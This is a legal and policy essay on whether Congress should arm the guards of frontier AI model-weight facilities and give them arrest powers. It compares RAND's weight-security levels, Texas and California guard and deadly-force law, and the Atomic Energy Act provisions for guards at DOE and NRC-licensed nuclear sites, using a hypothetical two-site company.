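# A federal statute to arm the guards of frontier AI model weights and let them make arrests

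## What the guards of an AI facility may do under present law

Private security guards in the United States work under state law, which determines who may hold a guard's license and which weapons a guard may carry. Most guards have about the same rights of arrest and self-defense as anyone else. Congress has made exceptions for a few kinds of site. Guards at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites carry firearms and make arrests under section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act, and section 161A of that act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission exempt guards at privately owned nuclear plants from certain gun laws.

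No such federal law appears to exist for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Some former officials, lawyers and people in the industry think data centers should perhaps have security closer to that of nuclear plants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). The value of a statute for AI guards would depend on what those guards can already do and whether guards are much use against the thefts people worry about.

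### The thing to protect

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well, and then anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why the weights deserve more protection than an AI company's other secrets. They carry the result of all the data, research and computing that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief gets that result without training the model. To run it, the thief needs only the model's general design, which the weights may reveal, and computers, at a cost that RAND estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

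RAND considered five settings in which the weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, the company's own internal use, the servers that answer customers, and machines that another organization runs on its own premises. A company with many customers may therefore hold live copies in several buildings, some of which it rents. RAND expected the size of the file, already terabytes in 2024, to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Its size offers some protection against slow copying over a network, but less against someone carrying a copy out of the building, since a drive that fits in a coat pocket can hold several terabytes.

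Theft of weights is also hard to undo because the thief takes a copy. The company still has its file and may not know that anything has happened. If the police find the stolen drive, nobody can show that it held the only copy, and once a copy is on the public internet, protecting the others is pointless. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A guard therefore has to stop the drive before it leaves, or at least before anyone plugs it in.

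### Which thefts a guard can stop

RAND listed 38 routes by which an attacker could reach a model's weights and sorted them into nine categories. Five of the categories, containing 20 of the routes, rely mainly on software flaws, stolen passwords, badly configured systems or the model itself. Arming the guards would not help stop a hacker abroad who uses one of these routes, because the hacker never comes near the facility.

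The category of unauthorized physical access has seven routes, which are a guard force's natural responsibility. They include walking up to a sensitive machine, slipping past the entry controls, planting a small device and breaking in while armed. RAND mentioned a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer, so an intruder does not need to carry anything out. The last route is military takeover, which no private guard force could prevent.

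Insiders are difficult for guards to stop. RAND classed bribery, extortion and planting a spy among job applicants as human intelligence. A guard cannot detect a bribe, but if the bribed engineer tries to leave with a drive, a search at the door may catch the theft. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how feasible the physical routes are but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, so the person a guard most needs to stop may well have a valid badge.

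RAND also defined five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand, and the demands on guards rise with them.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Guarding that RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data center |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a log of visitors |
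| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for hidden devices |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | More guards and digital systems, a log of every entry, no devices near the weights |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Heavier guarding again, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |

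RAND recommends more guarding at each security level, but its overview of the levels does not specify guns or powers of arrest. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Nevo, the study's first author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined, highly capable state. Better guards would close only part of that gap. RAND stated that heavy spending against one category of attack does not make up for weakness in another, so an armed-guard statute would not secure weights by itself, nor would excellent software if a company left its loading dock unwatched.

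### Attacks so far

Data centers have already come under physical attack. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf, hitting two in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaging one in Bahrain with a nearby explosion. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in one Amazon cloud region. The Uptime Institute, which studies data center failures, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Six months later, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that customers had permanently lost data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers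 of the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centers.

In the United States the violence has been smaller and mostly aimed at people. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, surveyed online comments on new construction and found threats to sabotage data centers. In April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data center and left a "No Data Centers" note, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026). The same month the Justice Department charged a 20-year-old Texan with throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of an AI company's chief executive. Prosecutors say he meant to kill the executive. In June police foiled a plot against a martial-arts event at the White House, and the accused group's grievances included data centers, according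 to the Miami Herald (2026).

The sites themselves have sometimes been targets. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) described protesters and anti-AI groups attacking generators and other outdoor equipment with homemade explosives. Earlier, in 2021, the FBI arrested a man who allegedly wanted to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia to "kill" most of the internet, according to The Star's *FBI* (2021).

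None of these accounts describes an attempt to take weights. The attackers wanted to destroy, frighten or kill. This is weaker evidence against attempted theft than it appears, because a competent thief would try to leave no trace, and the American Security Project notes that data centers have no general duty to report intrusions and rarely do. Still, a sponsor of an armed-guard bill who relied on the public record would have to cite sabotage rather than theft. Guards at the gate could also do nothing about much of what is on that record, such as a drone strike or a shooting at a councillor's house. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* adds that as the main buildings become harder to attack, attackers may turn to substations, cooling systems and contractors.

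### One company, two states

Suppose a company, Ostrander, trains its models on a campus it owns in West Texas. It keeps a second copy of the finished weights in a leased building in Santa Clara, California, which it shares with other tenants. The servers there handle requests from customers on the West Coast. A private security firm supplies armed guards at both sites. The copies are identical, so either would be equally useful to a thief.

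Ostrander decides how strong its security should be. Bloomberg Government found in April 2026 that security requirements for data centers had come largely from their owners, and that the Trump administration had not signaled that it wanted new ones specifically for data centers. State law regulates individual guards. In Texas, an armed guard needs a security officer commission from the Department of Public Safety under chapter 1702 of the Texas Occupations Code. In California, the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services registers guards and issues a separate permit for firearms. A Texas commission does not allow its holder to work as an armed guard in California, so Ostrander could not simply fly its Texas guards to Santa Clara in an emergency.

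Guard licensing includes a criminal-history check. According to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers, so a guard may have passed a check that federal law does not require of the engineers inside.

Texas and California also differ on weapons. Texas lets a commissioned guard carry most ordinary rifles and handguns. California's Penal Code bans many semi-automatic rifles as assault weapons, along with short-barreled rifles and the sale of magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Gun owners have fought parts of this in court for years, but a company has to plan its guard force around the current rules. In practice, the Santa Clara guards would be more lightly armed than the Texas guards, though both would protect the same weights.

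Neither force can have new machine guns. Under 18 U.S.C. 922(o), enacted in 1986, private possession of a machine gun is a crime unless the gun was lawfully possessed before the ban took effect. Ostrander could in principle buy one of these old registered guns for its Texas campus, at collectors' prices, but California's own ban rules that out in Santa Clara. The federal provision also exempts possession "by or under the authority of" the United States or a state, but a private company's guards ordinarily have no such authority. Nothing in the American record so far suggests that guards at AI facilities need automatic weapons.

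### Arrest

Without some special appointment, a guard can make only a citizen's arrest. Article 14.01 of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure lets any person arrest someone who commits a felony, or an offense against the public peace, in the arrester's presence or view. Ordinary trespass is a misdemeanor and usually falls outside this rule. Section 837 of California's Penal Code allows a private arrest for any public offense committed or attempted in the arrester's presence, including misdemeanors. So if a protester climbs Ostrander's fence and sits down, the guard in Santa Clara may make an arrest, while the guard in Texas can use reasonable force to end the trespass but should probably leave the arrest to the police.

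In the case of the engineer with the drive, though, Texas law helps the guard more than California law does. Stealing trade secrets can be a felony in both states, but the guard sees only a person with a drive. If the guard did not witness the offense, California law allows an arrest only if somebody has in fact committed a felony. A guard who detains an engineer whose drive turns out to hold only holiday photographs risks a claim for false imprisonment, however suspicious the situation looked. Under article 18.16 of the Texas Code of Criminal Procedure, an old provision, anyone with reasonable ground to believe that property is stolen may openly seize it, together with the suspect, and take both to a magistrate or a peace officer without delay.

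A sensible company would avoid relying on any of this by making consent to a search a condition of entering the building and searching everyone on the way out. This works well unless someone refuses to stop.

### Deadly force

The legal powers of guards at the two sites differ most on deadly force, meaning force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily harm. Both states allow a guard to shoot an attacker when necessary to prevent an imminent killing or grave injury. Armed robbers who stormed either building would normally meet that test at once, so guards at both sites would have much the same legal right to shoot them.

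Texas goes further and allows deadly force in defense of property. Section 9.42 of the penal code, as reprinted in a 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature, covers arson, burglary and robbery at any hour, but theft and criminal mischief only "during the nighttime". It also covers a thief or burglar who is running away with the property. The person who shoots must reasonably believe that deadly force is immediately necessary, and also that either nothing else would protect or recover the property or lesser force would put someone in serious danger. Under section 9.43, guards may protect property they do not own if they reasonably believe that the owner has asked them to or that they have a legal duty to do so, according to Public.Law's *Tex. Penal Code Section 9.43*.

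If the engineer runs for the parking lot with the drive, the crime is probably theft and not burglary, because the engineer had permission to be in the building. Section 9.42 might justify a Texas guard in shooting at night if no lesser means would do. It would not justify shooting during the day unless the engineer injured or threatened someone while escaping, which would make the theft a robbery. The 2025 bill proposed to delete the words about nighttime, which would remove this distinction by widening the right to shoot.

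Weights also raise a difficulty that other property does not. Sections 9.42 and 9.43 protect land and "tangible, movable property". The drive is tangible and might cost a few hundred dollars, but what matters to Ostrander is the pattern of numbers on it, which the company still has. If the engineer sent the same numbers out over a cable, probably nothing tangible would have moved. No one knows how a Texas jury would judge a guard who killed someone over the drive.

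In Santa Clara the guard may not shoot the fleeing engineer at any hour. The courts have narrowed Section 197 of California's Penal Code, which mentions the defense of property against felonies and reads broadly enough to suggest otherwise. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), a man had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage, and it hit an unarmed teenager in the face. The California Supreme Court upheld the man's conviction and held that burglary justifies deadly force only when it reasonably creates a fear of death or serious injury. A state appeals court ruled similarly that year in *People v. Piorkowski*, in which a citizen's gun killed a fleeing thief during an attempted arrest. California guards may still use reasonable force to grab, block and hold people.

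### Borrowed police powers

Ostrander can get stronger powers without Congress by hiring people who already have them. Off-duty police officers often work as private security, and in Texas they generally keep their authority to arrest. Some states go further. In Virginia, which has many data centers, a court may appoint a company's guards as special conservators of the peace, with powers of arrest that the court order defines. These arrangements depend on local police chiefs and judges, and they apply only within the state. They also leave in place the state's limits on the other guards' weapons.

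Section 9.21 of the Texas *Penal Code* provides a defense of public duty for conduct that a person reasonably believes the law requires or authorizes. The defense covers deadly force only if the person reasonably believes that a statute specifically requires it, or if it occurs in the lawful conduct of war. The importance of the weights to national security would not alone meet either condition, nor would a federal law that merely permitted AI guards to shoot. The drafters of a federal law would have to impose a duty to shoot, which seems unwise, or override the state rule outright.

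## Armed contractor guards at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites

Workers at the Pantex plant, near Amarillo, Texas, assemble and take apart American nuclear weapons. The government owns the plant, and a company runs it for the Department of Energy (DOE). The armed guards there work under federal authority, but they are contractor guards, which means they are employed by a private company working for a federal agency.

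Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act, a single paragraph in title 42 of the U.S. Code, lets contractor guards at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites carry guns and make arrests. The department's *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (10 CFR Part 1047) sets out in a few pages how guards may use these powers. The statute and regulation are an obvious model for an AI statute because they already give federal powers to privately employed guards.

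### Who may carry a gun

Section 161k gives the power to arm guards to "the Commission", meaning the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in 1974. According to a note in the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024), a compilation of the act as amended, the commission's functions went partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and partly to an energy research agency. The research agency's share later passed to the Secretary of Energy, who now has the power to arm the guards at Pantex.

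The Secretary may arm DOE's own officers and employees when that seems necessary for "the common defense and security". The same test applies to contractors' employees, who must also be protecting property "under the jurisdiction of the United States" that is at a facility the government owns or has under contract, or is being transported to or from one. These guards may work for a subcontractor at any tier.

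The permission applies only while guards are on duty, and Congress left almost everything else to the Secretary. Section 161k does not list sites, set a standard for deciding which sites need armed guards, require training or limit the type of gun. The department fills many of these gaps through training rules and internal orders such as *Protection Program Operations* (2016), which covers the management of both federal and contractor forces.

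Section 161k also does not expressly override other gun laws. Section 161A, which covers guards at privately owned nuclear plants, does. In the U.S. Code, *Use of firearms by security personnel* (2014) begins by listing the federal gun laws it overrides. Guards at DOE sites have to rely on the permission to "carry firearms", which is probably enough. The federal ban on new machine guns exempts possession under the authority of the United States, and a state could hardly punish a guard for carrying a gun that Congress has allowed. Still, the drafter of a new statute has no reason to leave this to inference, especially for sites in states with gun laws as strict as California's.

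### Guns in 1953, arrests in 1981

Private companies had run the atomic bomb plants for the government since the Second World War, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept the arrangement. Any law on guns at those plants therefore had to cover contractors. The law of July 31, 1953, reprinted in Udell's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Amendments* (1976), let the commission arm its own staff and those contractor employees "engaged in guard duties at facilities owned by the United States". It also let Congress's atomic energy committee permit its own members, employees and consultants to carry guns.

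The 1953 law required the government to own the facility. By 1981, the law instead required the United States to own the property being guarded there, and the facility itself could merely be under contract to the government. The U.S. Code lists no amendment to the subsection before 1981, so this wording presumably dates from 1954, when Congress rewrote the whole act.

For 28 years, a contractor guard at a bomb plant could carry a gun under federal law but had to rely on state law or a separate appointment to detain anyone. The U.S. Congress added a power of arrest in one section of *Public Law 97-90* (1981), the annual act authorizing DOE's national security spending. Congress did not state in the text why guards needed to make arrests, but it was evidently concerned about physical security, since the same act authorized $34.6 million for safeguards improvements at the Savannah River Plant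 in South Carolina and $4.4 million for perimeter security at a fuel plant in Idaho.

DOE issued Part 1047 less than four years later, on July 31, 1985, according to the source note to the Department of Energy's *Scope* (1985), the section on whom the rules cover. In November 1986 Congress amended section 161k again. It extended the permission to carry guns to employees of subcontractors and to guards protecting property in transit, and it replaced the requirement that the United States own the property with the looser requirement of "jurisdiction". But it also restricted where contractor guards could make arrests and required the Attorney General to approve the guidelines.

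DOE never added the new restriction on arrests to Part 1047. The restriction still binds contractor guards because it is in the statute, but a guard who had read only the regulation would not know about it.

### When a guard may arrest

Section 161k lets a guard make arrests without a warrant while on duty and in connection with that duty. The guard may arrest anyone who commits a federal offense, including a misdemeanor, in the guard's presence. The guard may also arrest someone for a felony without having seen it, given reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed or is committing one.

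Suppose a clerk at Pantex tells a guard that a visitor photographed a restricted building earlier that day. Unauthorized photography there can be a federal misdemeanor, but section 161k does not let the guard arrest the visitor for it, because the guard did not see it happen. If the clerk instead credibly reports that the visitor has obtained weapon designs to pass to a foreign government, the guard may make an arrest based on the report, because that would be a felony.

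The felony rule also protects a guard who makes a reasonable mistake. Ostrander's guard in California could be sued for false imprisonment if the engineer with the drive turned out to be innocent. A DOE guard needs reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a felony, and the arrest stays lawful even if that belief is wrong.

Contractor guards are also subject to the 1986 limit, which lets them arrest a person only within the area of the offense or in direct flight from it. Section 161k does not define direct flight. The term would probably cover a guard who follows a thief's car out of the gate and down the highway, but not one who goes to the thief's house the next morning. DOE's federal employees have no such limit, which makes sense for those who escort weapons across the country.

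Guards may use the arrest power only to enforce laws about United States property in the custody of DOE, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a contractor of either, or to enforce the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. These limits apply to federal employees as well as contractors. They do not remove any arrest power a guard has under other laws.

The Attorney General must approve DOE's guidelines on these powers. This gives the Justice Department, whose lawyers would prosecute most of the people guards arrest, a veto over the rules, but no say over which people DOE arms or which sites they protect. It is hard for an outsider to check whether the Attorney General has approved a change. When DOE amended Part 1047 in 2015, its notice in the Federal Register (2015) described the requirement and recorded the Secretary's approval but not the Attorney General's, though the Attorney General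 may well have given it. A new statute could require the agency to publish the approval.

### The list of crimes

Part 1047 contains a closed list of crimes, with 27 entries, because guards cannot be expected to work out which federal laws are "regarding the property of the United States". DOE added assault to the list in 2015. A few crimes appear as both felonies and misdemeanors.

| | Felonies (guard saw the crime or has reasonable grounds) | Misdemeanors (guard saw the crime) |
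|---|---|---|
| Crimes involving federal property in the custody of DOE or its contractors | Sabotage, arson, robbery, explosives offenses, theft or damage above $100, removal of records, forged passes, attacks on vehicles or communication lines, civil disorder, crimes with nuclear material, conspiracy to commit a felony | Theft or damage up to $100, misuse of official badges, a lesser explosives offense, conspiracy to commit a misdemeanor |
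| Crimes under the Atomic Energy Act | Passing on, receiving or tampering with Restricted Data, and other serious violations of the act | Disclosing Restricted Data, trespassing at a DOE site, photographing one |

Restricted Data is the act's name for secret information about nuclear weapons and the production and use of nuclear material.

Several crimes in the upper row, such as civil disorder and conspiracy, need not involve federal property. DOE therefore allows a guard to make an arrest for any crime in that row only if United States property in the custody of DOE or its contractors is involved. This condition is particularly important for sabotage, because the federal sabotage statutes can apply to a privately owned factory that makes goods for national defense. A DOE guard could not make an arrest under those statutes there unless such property was also involved.

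The regulation's dollar figures are out of date because Congress has since raised the line between misdemeanor and felony to $1,000 for both theft of government property and damage to it. A guard who relied on the regulation might therefore mistake a $500 theft for a felony and arrest someone on a colleague's report, when the statute allows that arrest only if the guard saw the theft. An AI statute could omit dollar amounts and refer to felonies and misdemeanors as other laws define them.

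The list does not include state crimes. Section 161k gives a guard no power to arrest a driver who arrives drunk at the gate or an employee who punches another in the cafeteria. Part 1047 leaves such cases to the police unless the guard can make a citizen's arrest under state law, is a state peace officer, or has been deputized by the state, the U.S. Marshals Service, or another federal agency. On DOE land where the federal government has special territorial jurisdiction, the Assimilative Crimes Act turns many state crimes into federal ones. Part 1047 does not settle what guards may do about those crimes and refers the question to DOE's local lawyers.

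Federal crimes missing from the list are treated the same way. The list omits computer intrusion and theft of trade secrets, although it covers theft of a government-owned drive, whatever the drive holds. The act limits arrests by subject but contains no list, so Part 1047 is not quite right to attribute these gaps to the act. DOE wrote the list and can add to it, within the act's limits, without going back to Congress.

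### Assault on a federal officer

On April 29, 2015, DOE added 18 U.S.C. 111, the crime of assaulting, resisting or impeding a federal officer, to the list of crimes for which guards may make arrests. Only guards who are federal employees may arrest for it. A footnote in the Federal Register confirmed that contractor guards could still arrest for the property crimes on the list.

DOE said it wanted the power so that its federal agents could protect nuclear weapons, components and material during shipment, and it argued that a person who impedes a guard also threatens the property. It did not explain why contractor guards should not have the same power. They may be less likely to meet a hostile driver on a public highway, but they stand at the gates where protesters gather.

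The argument about property was necessary because section 161k gives guards no general power to arrest people for violence. A law against assaulting a guard concerns federal property only indirectly, and a defendant could reasonably dispute that it does so at all. DOE strengthened its position by keeping the condition that federal property must be involved, but that condition may exclude a shove in a parking lot far from anything the guard protects.

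The assault statute protects federal officers and employees, and also "any person assisting" them in their duties, which may include a contractor guard. So a protester who hits a contractor guard may commit a federal crime for which the new rule does not let that guard make an arrest under Part 1047. Unless the protester has committed another crime on the list, such as trespass, the guard must make a citizen's arrest or wait for the police. The drafters of an AI statute could avoid this by including assault on a guard among the crimes for which any covered guard may make an arrest.

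The amendment also contains a drafting error. DOE says in its explanation that the paragraphs on felony and misdemeanor arrests now cover the new crime, but the printed paragraphs still refer only to the older parts of the list. The statute supplies the missing standards, so the error probably does little harm. Commenters might have caught it, but DOE skipped public comment and put the rule into force the day it was published, saying that shipments were under way and delay would be contrary to the public interest.

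### After the arrest

Part 1047 defines an arrest broadly enough to include any detention that shows an intention to take the person into custody and puts the person under the guard's control. A guard therefore cannot avoid the rules on arrests by calling the detention a security hold.

The guard should first announce their authority, for example by saying "Security Officer", and tell the person being arrested that they are under arrest. A guard may skip this if it would be useless or dangerous. The guard may then search the person for weapons and evidence, as well as the area within reach, where the person might grab a weapon or destroy evidence. Part 1047 does not extend this search to places farther away, such as a locker across the building. Guards again take harder questions about searches to DOE's local lawyers.

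After an arrest, DOE guards must give a Miranda warning, which tells suspects of their right not to incriminate themselves. If giving it would be dangerous, they can wait until the danger passes. This goes beyond what the Supreme Court requires of the police, who need to give the warning only before they question someone in custody. The guards may ask only what they need to know for security or safety, such as where a bomb is, unless the law enforcement officers responsible for the case permit more. The same limits apply to asking for a signed statement.

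A guard who arrests someone hands them over to the FBI, the U.S. Marshals or the local police "as soon as practicable", and those agencies investigate. Section 161k gives guards no power to carry out search warrants or to look for a suspect after losing track of them.

During an arrest, guards may use physical force that is reasonable and necessary to seize the person, prevent an escape, or defend themselves or others. Insults alone never justify force. These rules are conventional, and a drafter could copy them almost word for word for private sites.

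### Deadly force

The rule on deadly force is less conventional. The Department of Energy allows such force only in extreme necessity, when lesser means have failed or a guard cannot reasonably use them. A guard who can safely tackle a thief must do that. If feasible, the guard must give a warning, such as an order to halt, before firing, and warning shots are forbidden. Within these limits a guard may use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary for one of five purposes:

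- to protect a guard who reasonably believes that he or she is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- to prevent a serious offense against people that puts them in imminent danger of death or serious injury, such as blowing up an occupied building;
- to stop anyone from stealing, sabotaging or seizing control of a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive;
- to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain enriched uranium, where a large enough quantity is present;
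- to catch someone whom the guard reasonably believes has committed one of these offenses, or who is escaping with a weapon or explosive or otherwise poses a significant threat of death or serious injury unless caught at once.

Self-defense and the defense of other people would justify a shooting in any state. The provisions on weapons and nuclear material go further by allowing deadly force to protect things. Suppose a technician at Pantex, unarmed and alone, runs for the gate at noon with a plutonium part in a bag. The technician threatens nobody in the ordinary sense. The Texas law on property would not justify shooting the technician, because it covers simple theft only at night. Part 1047 would let a guard shoot if nothing less would stop the technician.

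The deadly force rule sets no minimum amount for nuclear weapons. For nuclear material, DOE uses four categories based on the quantity of material and how readily someone could make a weapon from it, with Category I the most dangerous. Guards may use deadly force if the area or shipment holds a Category I or II quantity, or if they reasonably believe that it does. The test depends on how much material is in the area or shipment, not how much the thief has taken, so a guard does not have to guess what the thief is carrying. "Unauthorized control" also covers an intruder who seizes a vault and stays in it.

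A footnote connects these provisions to the rule on fleeing suspects by stating that DOE considers all the offenses in the first four to "pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm". The wording closely resembles that of *Tennessee v. Garner*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 1985, four months before DOE issued Part 1047. In that case, a Memphis police officer had shot an unarmed 15-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The court held that police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to think that he or she presents "a significant threat of death or serious physical injury".

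Under that test, a thief running away with a bag of jewelry is not enough of a threat to justify shooting. The footnote treats the theft of plutonium as a threat in itself, whatever the thief's manner or intentions, so a guard doesn't have to judge in a second or two what the thief plans to do with the material. The footnote cannot bind a court, which would decide for itself whether the shooting was constitutional. The agency's judgment about plutonium is easy to defend because the material could end up in a bomb. An agency that wrote the same footnote about model weights would need its own evidence that their theft threatens lives.

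DOE has not extended the rule to secrets. Part 1047 applies to guards who protect classified matter, and they may make arrests for passing or receiving Restricted Data, but the theft of documents is not among the five purposes for which they may use deadly force. If a spy walks out of Pantex with the complete design of a warhead and threatens nobody, the guards may chase, tackle and arrest the spy, but the theft alone does not allow them to shoot. This seems the most telling precedent in Part 1047 for using guards to protect information, because a warhead design is among the most dangerous information there is.

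The permission to kill also has a weak legal basis, because it comes from a regulation and section 161k does not mention deadly force. The Texas defense of public duty would not protect a Pantex guard, since outside war it needs a statute that requires deadly force, and even the regulation only permits it. A guard on trial in Texas for killing the technician would instead have to argue that federal law prevents the prosecution. Federal officers have had that protection since *In re Neagle* (1890), in which the Supreme Court freed a deputy marshal whom California had held for killing a man while protecting a federal judge. It is less clear whether a contractor's employee has the same protection. If Congress wants AI guards to have it, the statute itself should provide it.

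### If the property is private

Section 161k does not currently cover Ostrander's guards. They work for a security firm that Ostrander hired, and the firm is not a DOE contractor, so the Secretary cannot authorize its employees. Ostrander also owns the West Texas campus and the weights, and the government does not have the campus under contract.

A federal contract could solve both problems. If DOE hired Ostrander to train a model and the contract required guards, the security firm could become a subcontractor and the campus a contracted facility, even though Ostrander would still own the campus.

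Section 161k is harder to apply to the weights. A guard must be protecting property "under the jurisdiction of the United States". Congress probably meant property over which the government has some particular control, since almost everything in the country is under federal jurisdiction in some sense and the phrase would otherwise exclude next to nothing. Weights that Ostrander made for DOE under contract might qualify, but those it made for its own customers would not. A company with one federal contract could have both kinds on the same campus.

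Even if the weights qualified, the guards might be unable to arrest a thief. In 1986 Congress changed "owned by" to "under the jurisdiction of" in the sentence about guns, but the sentence about arrests still refers to "the property of the United States". Federal law could therefore let a guard carry a gun to protect property that the government controls but does not own, without giving the guard power under the property clause to arrest someone who steals it. A drafter who copied section 161k and changed only the first sentence would reproduce this gap.

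The clause on Atomic Energy Act crimes does not depend on who owns the property. A person who passes Restricted Data to a foreign government may commit a felony even if a private company produced the information. The deadly-force rule for nuclear material does not mention ownership either, and applies because of what the material is. Both show that Congress or an agency can protect a dangerous thing without making it federal property. As written, neither helps Ostrander, because weights are not nuclear material and are Restricted Data only if they contain nuclear secrets.

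An AI statute would need its own list of crimes, including trespass at covered sites as well as theft of weights. At Pantex, a guard can arrest a person who climbs the fence because trespass on a DOE site is a federal misdemeanor. At Ostrander's Texas campus, the same act is ordinarily only a state misdemeanor, for which a private guard usually cannot make an arrest. If Congress let guards there arrest people for federal crimes but did not make trespass one of those crimes, they would still have to wait for the police.

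## How private nuclear plants are freed from state gun laws

Pacific Gas and Electric owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant on California's central coast. The plant's guards are licensee guards, meaning they protect a privately owned site licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Without special permission, they would face much the same California gun laws as Ostrander's guards in Santa Clara, including the ban on many semi-automatic rifles.

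Section 161A of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC give that permission. It is a closer model for an AI statute than section 161k, because the site, the property and the guards can all be private. It is also much narrower, since it deals almost entirely with guns.

### The laws that give way

Section 161A lets the NRC authorize the guards of a licensed company or its security contractor to obtain, carry and use guns that other laws forbid. The permission can cover anything from handguns to machine guns, as well as ammunition and large magazines. The text in the U.S. Code overrides seven federal provisions.

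| Federal provision | What it ordinarily restricts |
|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 922(o) | Private possession of new machine guns |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(a)(4) | Moving machine guns and short-barreled guns between states without federal approval |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(b)(4) | Dealers' sales of those weapons without federal approval |
| 18 U.S.C. 922(a)(5) | Private transfers of guns to residents of another state |
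| 18 U.S.C. 922(b)(2) | Dealers' sales that would break state or local law |
| 18 U.S.C. 925(d)(3) and 26 U.S.C. 5844 | Imports of guns without a sporting purpose, and of machine guns and short-barreled guns |

The other federal gun laws still apply. A plant that wants machine guns must register them, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) must approve each transfer in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Preemption Authority, Enhanced Weapons Authority, and Firearms Background Checks* (2023), a draft guide for plant owners, also rules out grenades, armor-piercing ammunition and rifled weapons above .50 caliber.

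Section 161A also overrides any state or local law that "prohibits" guards from having or using the listed weapons. The guide describes hypothetical cases in which the NRC could exempt a company from such laws. In one, a state bans semi-automatic rifles and large magazines that a plant's guards already carry. In another, a state limits how many pistols a buyer may purchase in a month, so the plant cannot keep its stock up to date. In a third, a company escorts spent fuel through states that ban its guards' rifles or require special permits for them.

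Section 161A borrows federal definitions for most of the weapons it names, but it does not define "semiautomatic assault weapon" or "large capacity ammunition feeding device". The federal definitions of those terms expired with the federal assault weapons ban in September 2004, less than a year before Congress passed section 161A. The omission has probably done little harm, because the state law at issue will usually have its own definition. An AI statute could avoid the problem by referring to any firearm or magazine that state law forbids.

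### Which guards qualify

The NRC must find that the guards need the permission for their official duties, have completed the required training, will use the weapons only on duty, and are protecting something that qualifies. This can be a facility that the NRC has designated, or radioactive material or other property that the NRC considers important to national defense or public health, including property in transit.

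Section 161A does not exempt guards from the federal and state laws that bar certain categories of people, such as those with felony convictions, from having guns. California can therefore still decide who is unfit to carry a gun as a guard at Diablo Canyon, though it can no longer decide which guns the guards there carry.

The Attorney General checks each guard's background through the FBI. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Firearms background checks for armed security personnel*, the company sends the guard's fingerprints and a form to the NRC, which passes them to the FBI. The FBI compares the fingerprints with its records and runs the guard's details through the system it uses for sales by gun dealers. The result is "proceed", "delayed" or "denied". The company must take a guard off armed duty if the result is "delayed" or "denied", even though "delayed" may mean only that the FBI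 needs more information.

The company must repeat the check at least every five years, and usually when a guard returns after leaving the job for more than a week. Guards have 72 hours to report anything that would bar them from having a gun. The rule also covers firearms instructors, the people who repair the weapons and anyone with access to the armory. An AI statute should cover the same people, because someone with access to the weapons can be as dangerous as a guard.

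### What state law still controls

Section 161A does not mention arrest. A licensee guard who catches an intruder at Diablo Canyon has to rely on California's rules for a citizen's arrest, unless the guard also holds an appointment that carries arrest powers.

State laws that require guards to register, pass a course or carry a license also appear to still apply, because they regulate an occupation rather than prohibit a weapon. Permits for particular weapons are a harder case, because a person without the permit may not carry the gun. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would consider exempting a company from permit or registration rules that substantially burden its security plan, but the commission's staff doubted that such rules usually impose that burden. The commission decides these requests case by case, so a company cannot assume that its guards may ignore a state permit requirement.

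The word "use" creates a more serious ambiguity. Section 161A overrides state laws that prohibit the "use" of a handgun or rifle, and a guard on trial for a shooting might argue that these include homicide law. The argument seems weak, because homicide law forbids unjustified killing by any means and courts do not readily assume that Congress meant to displace a state's basic criminal law. The guard could also argue for the kind of immunity that federal officers have, because the NRC had authorized the use of the weapon, but section 161A does not guarantee it.

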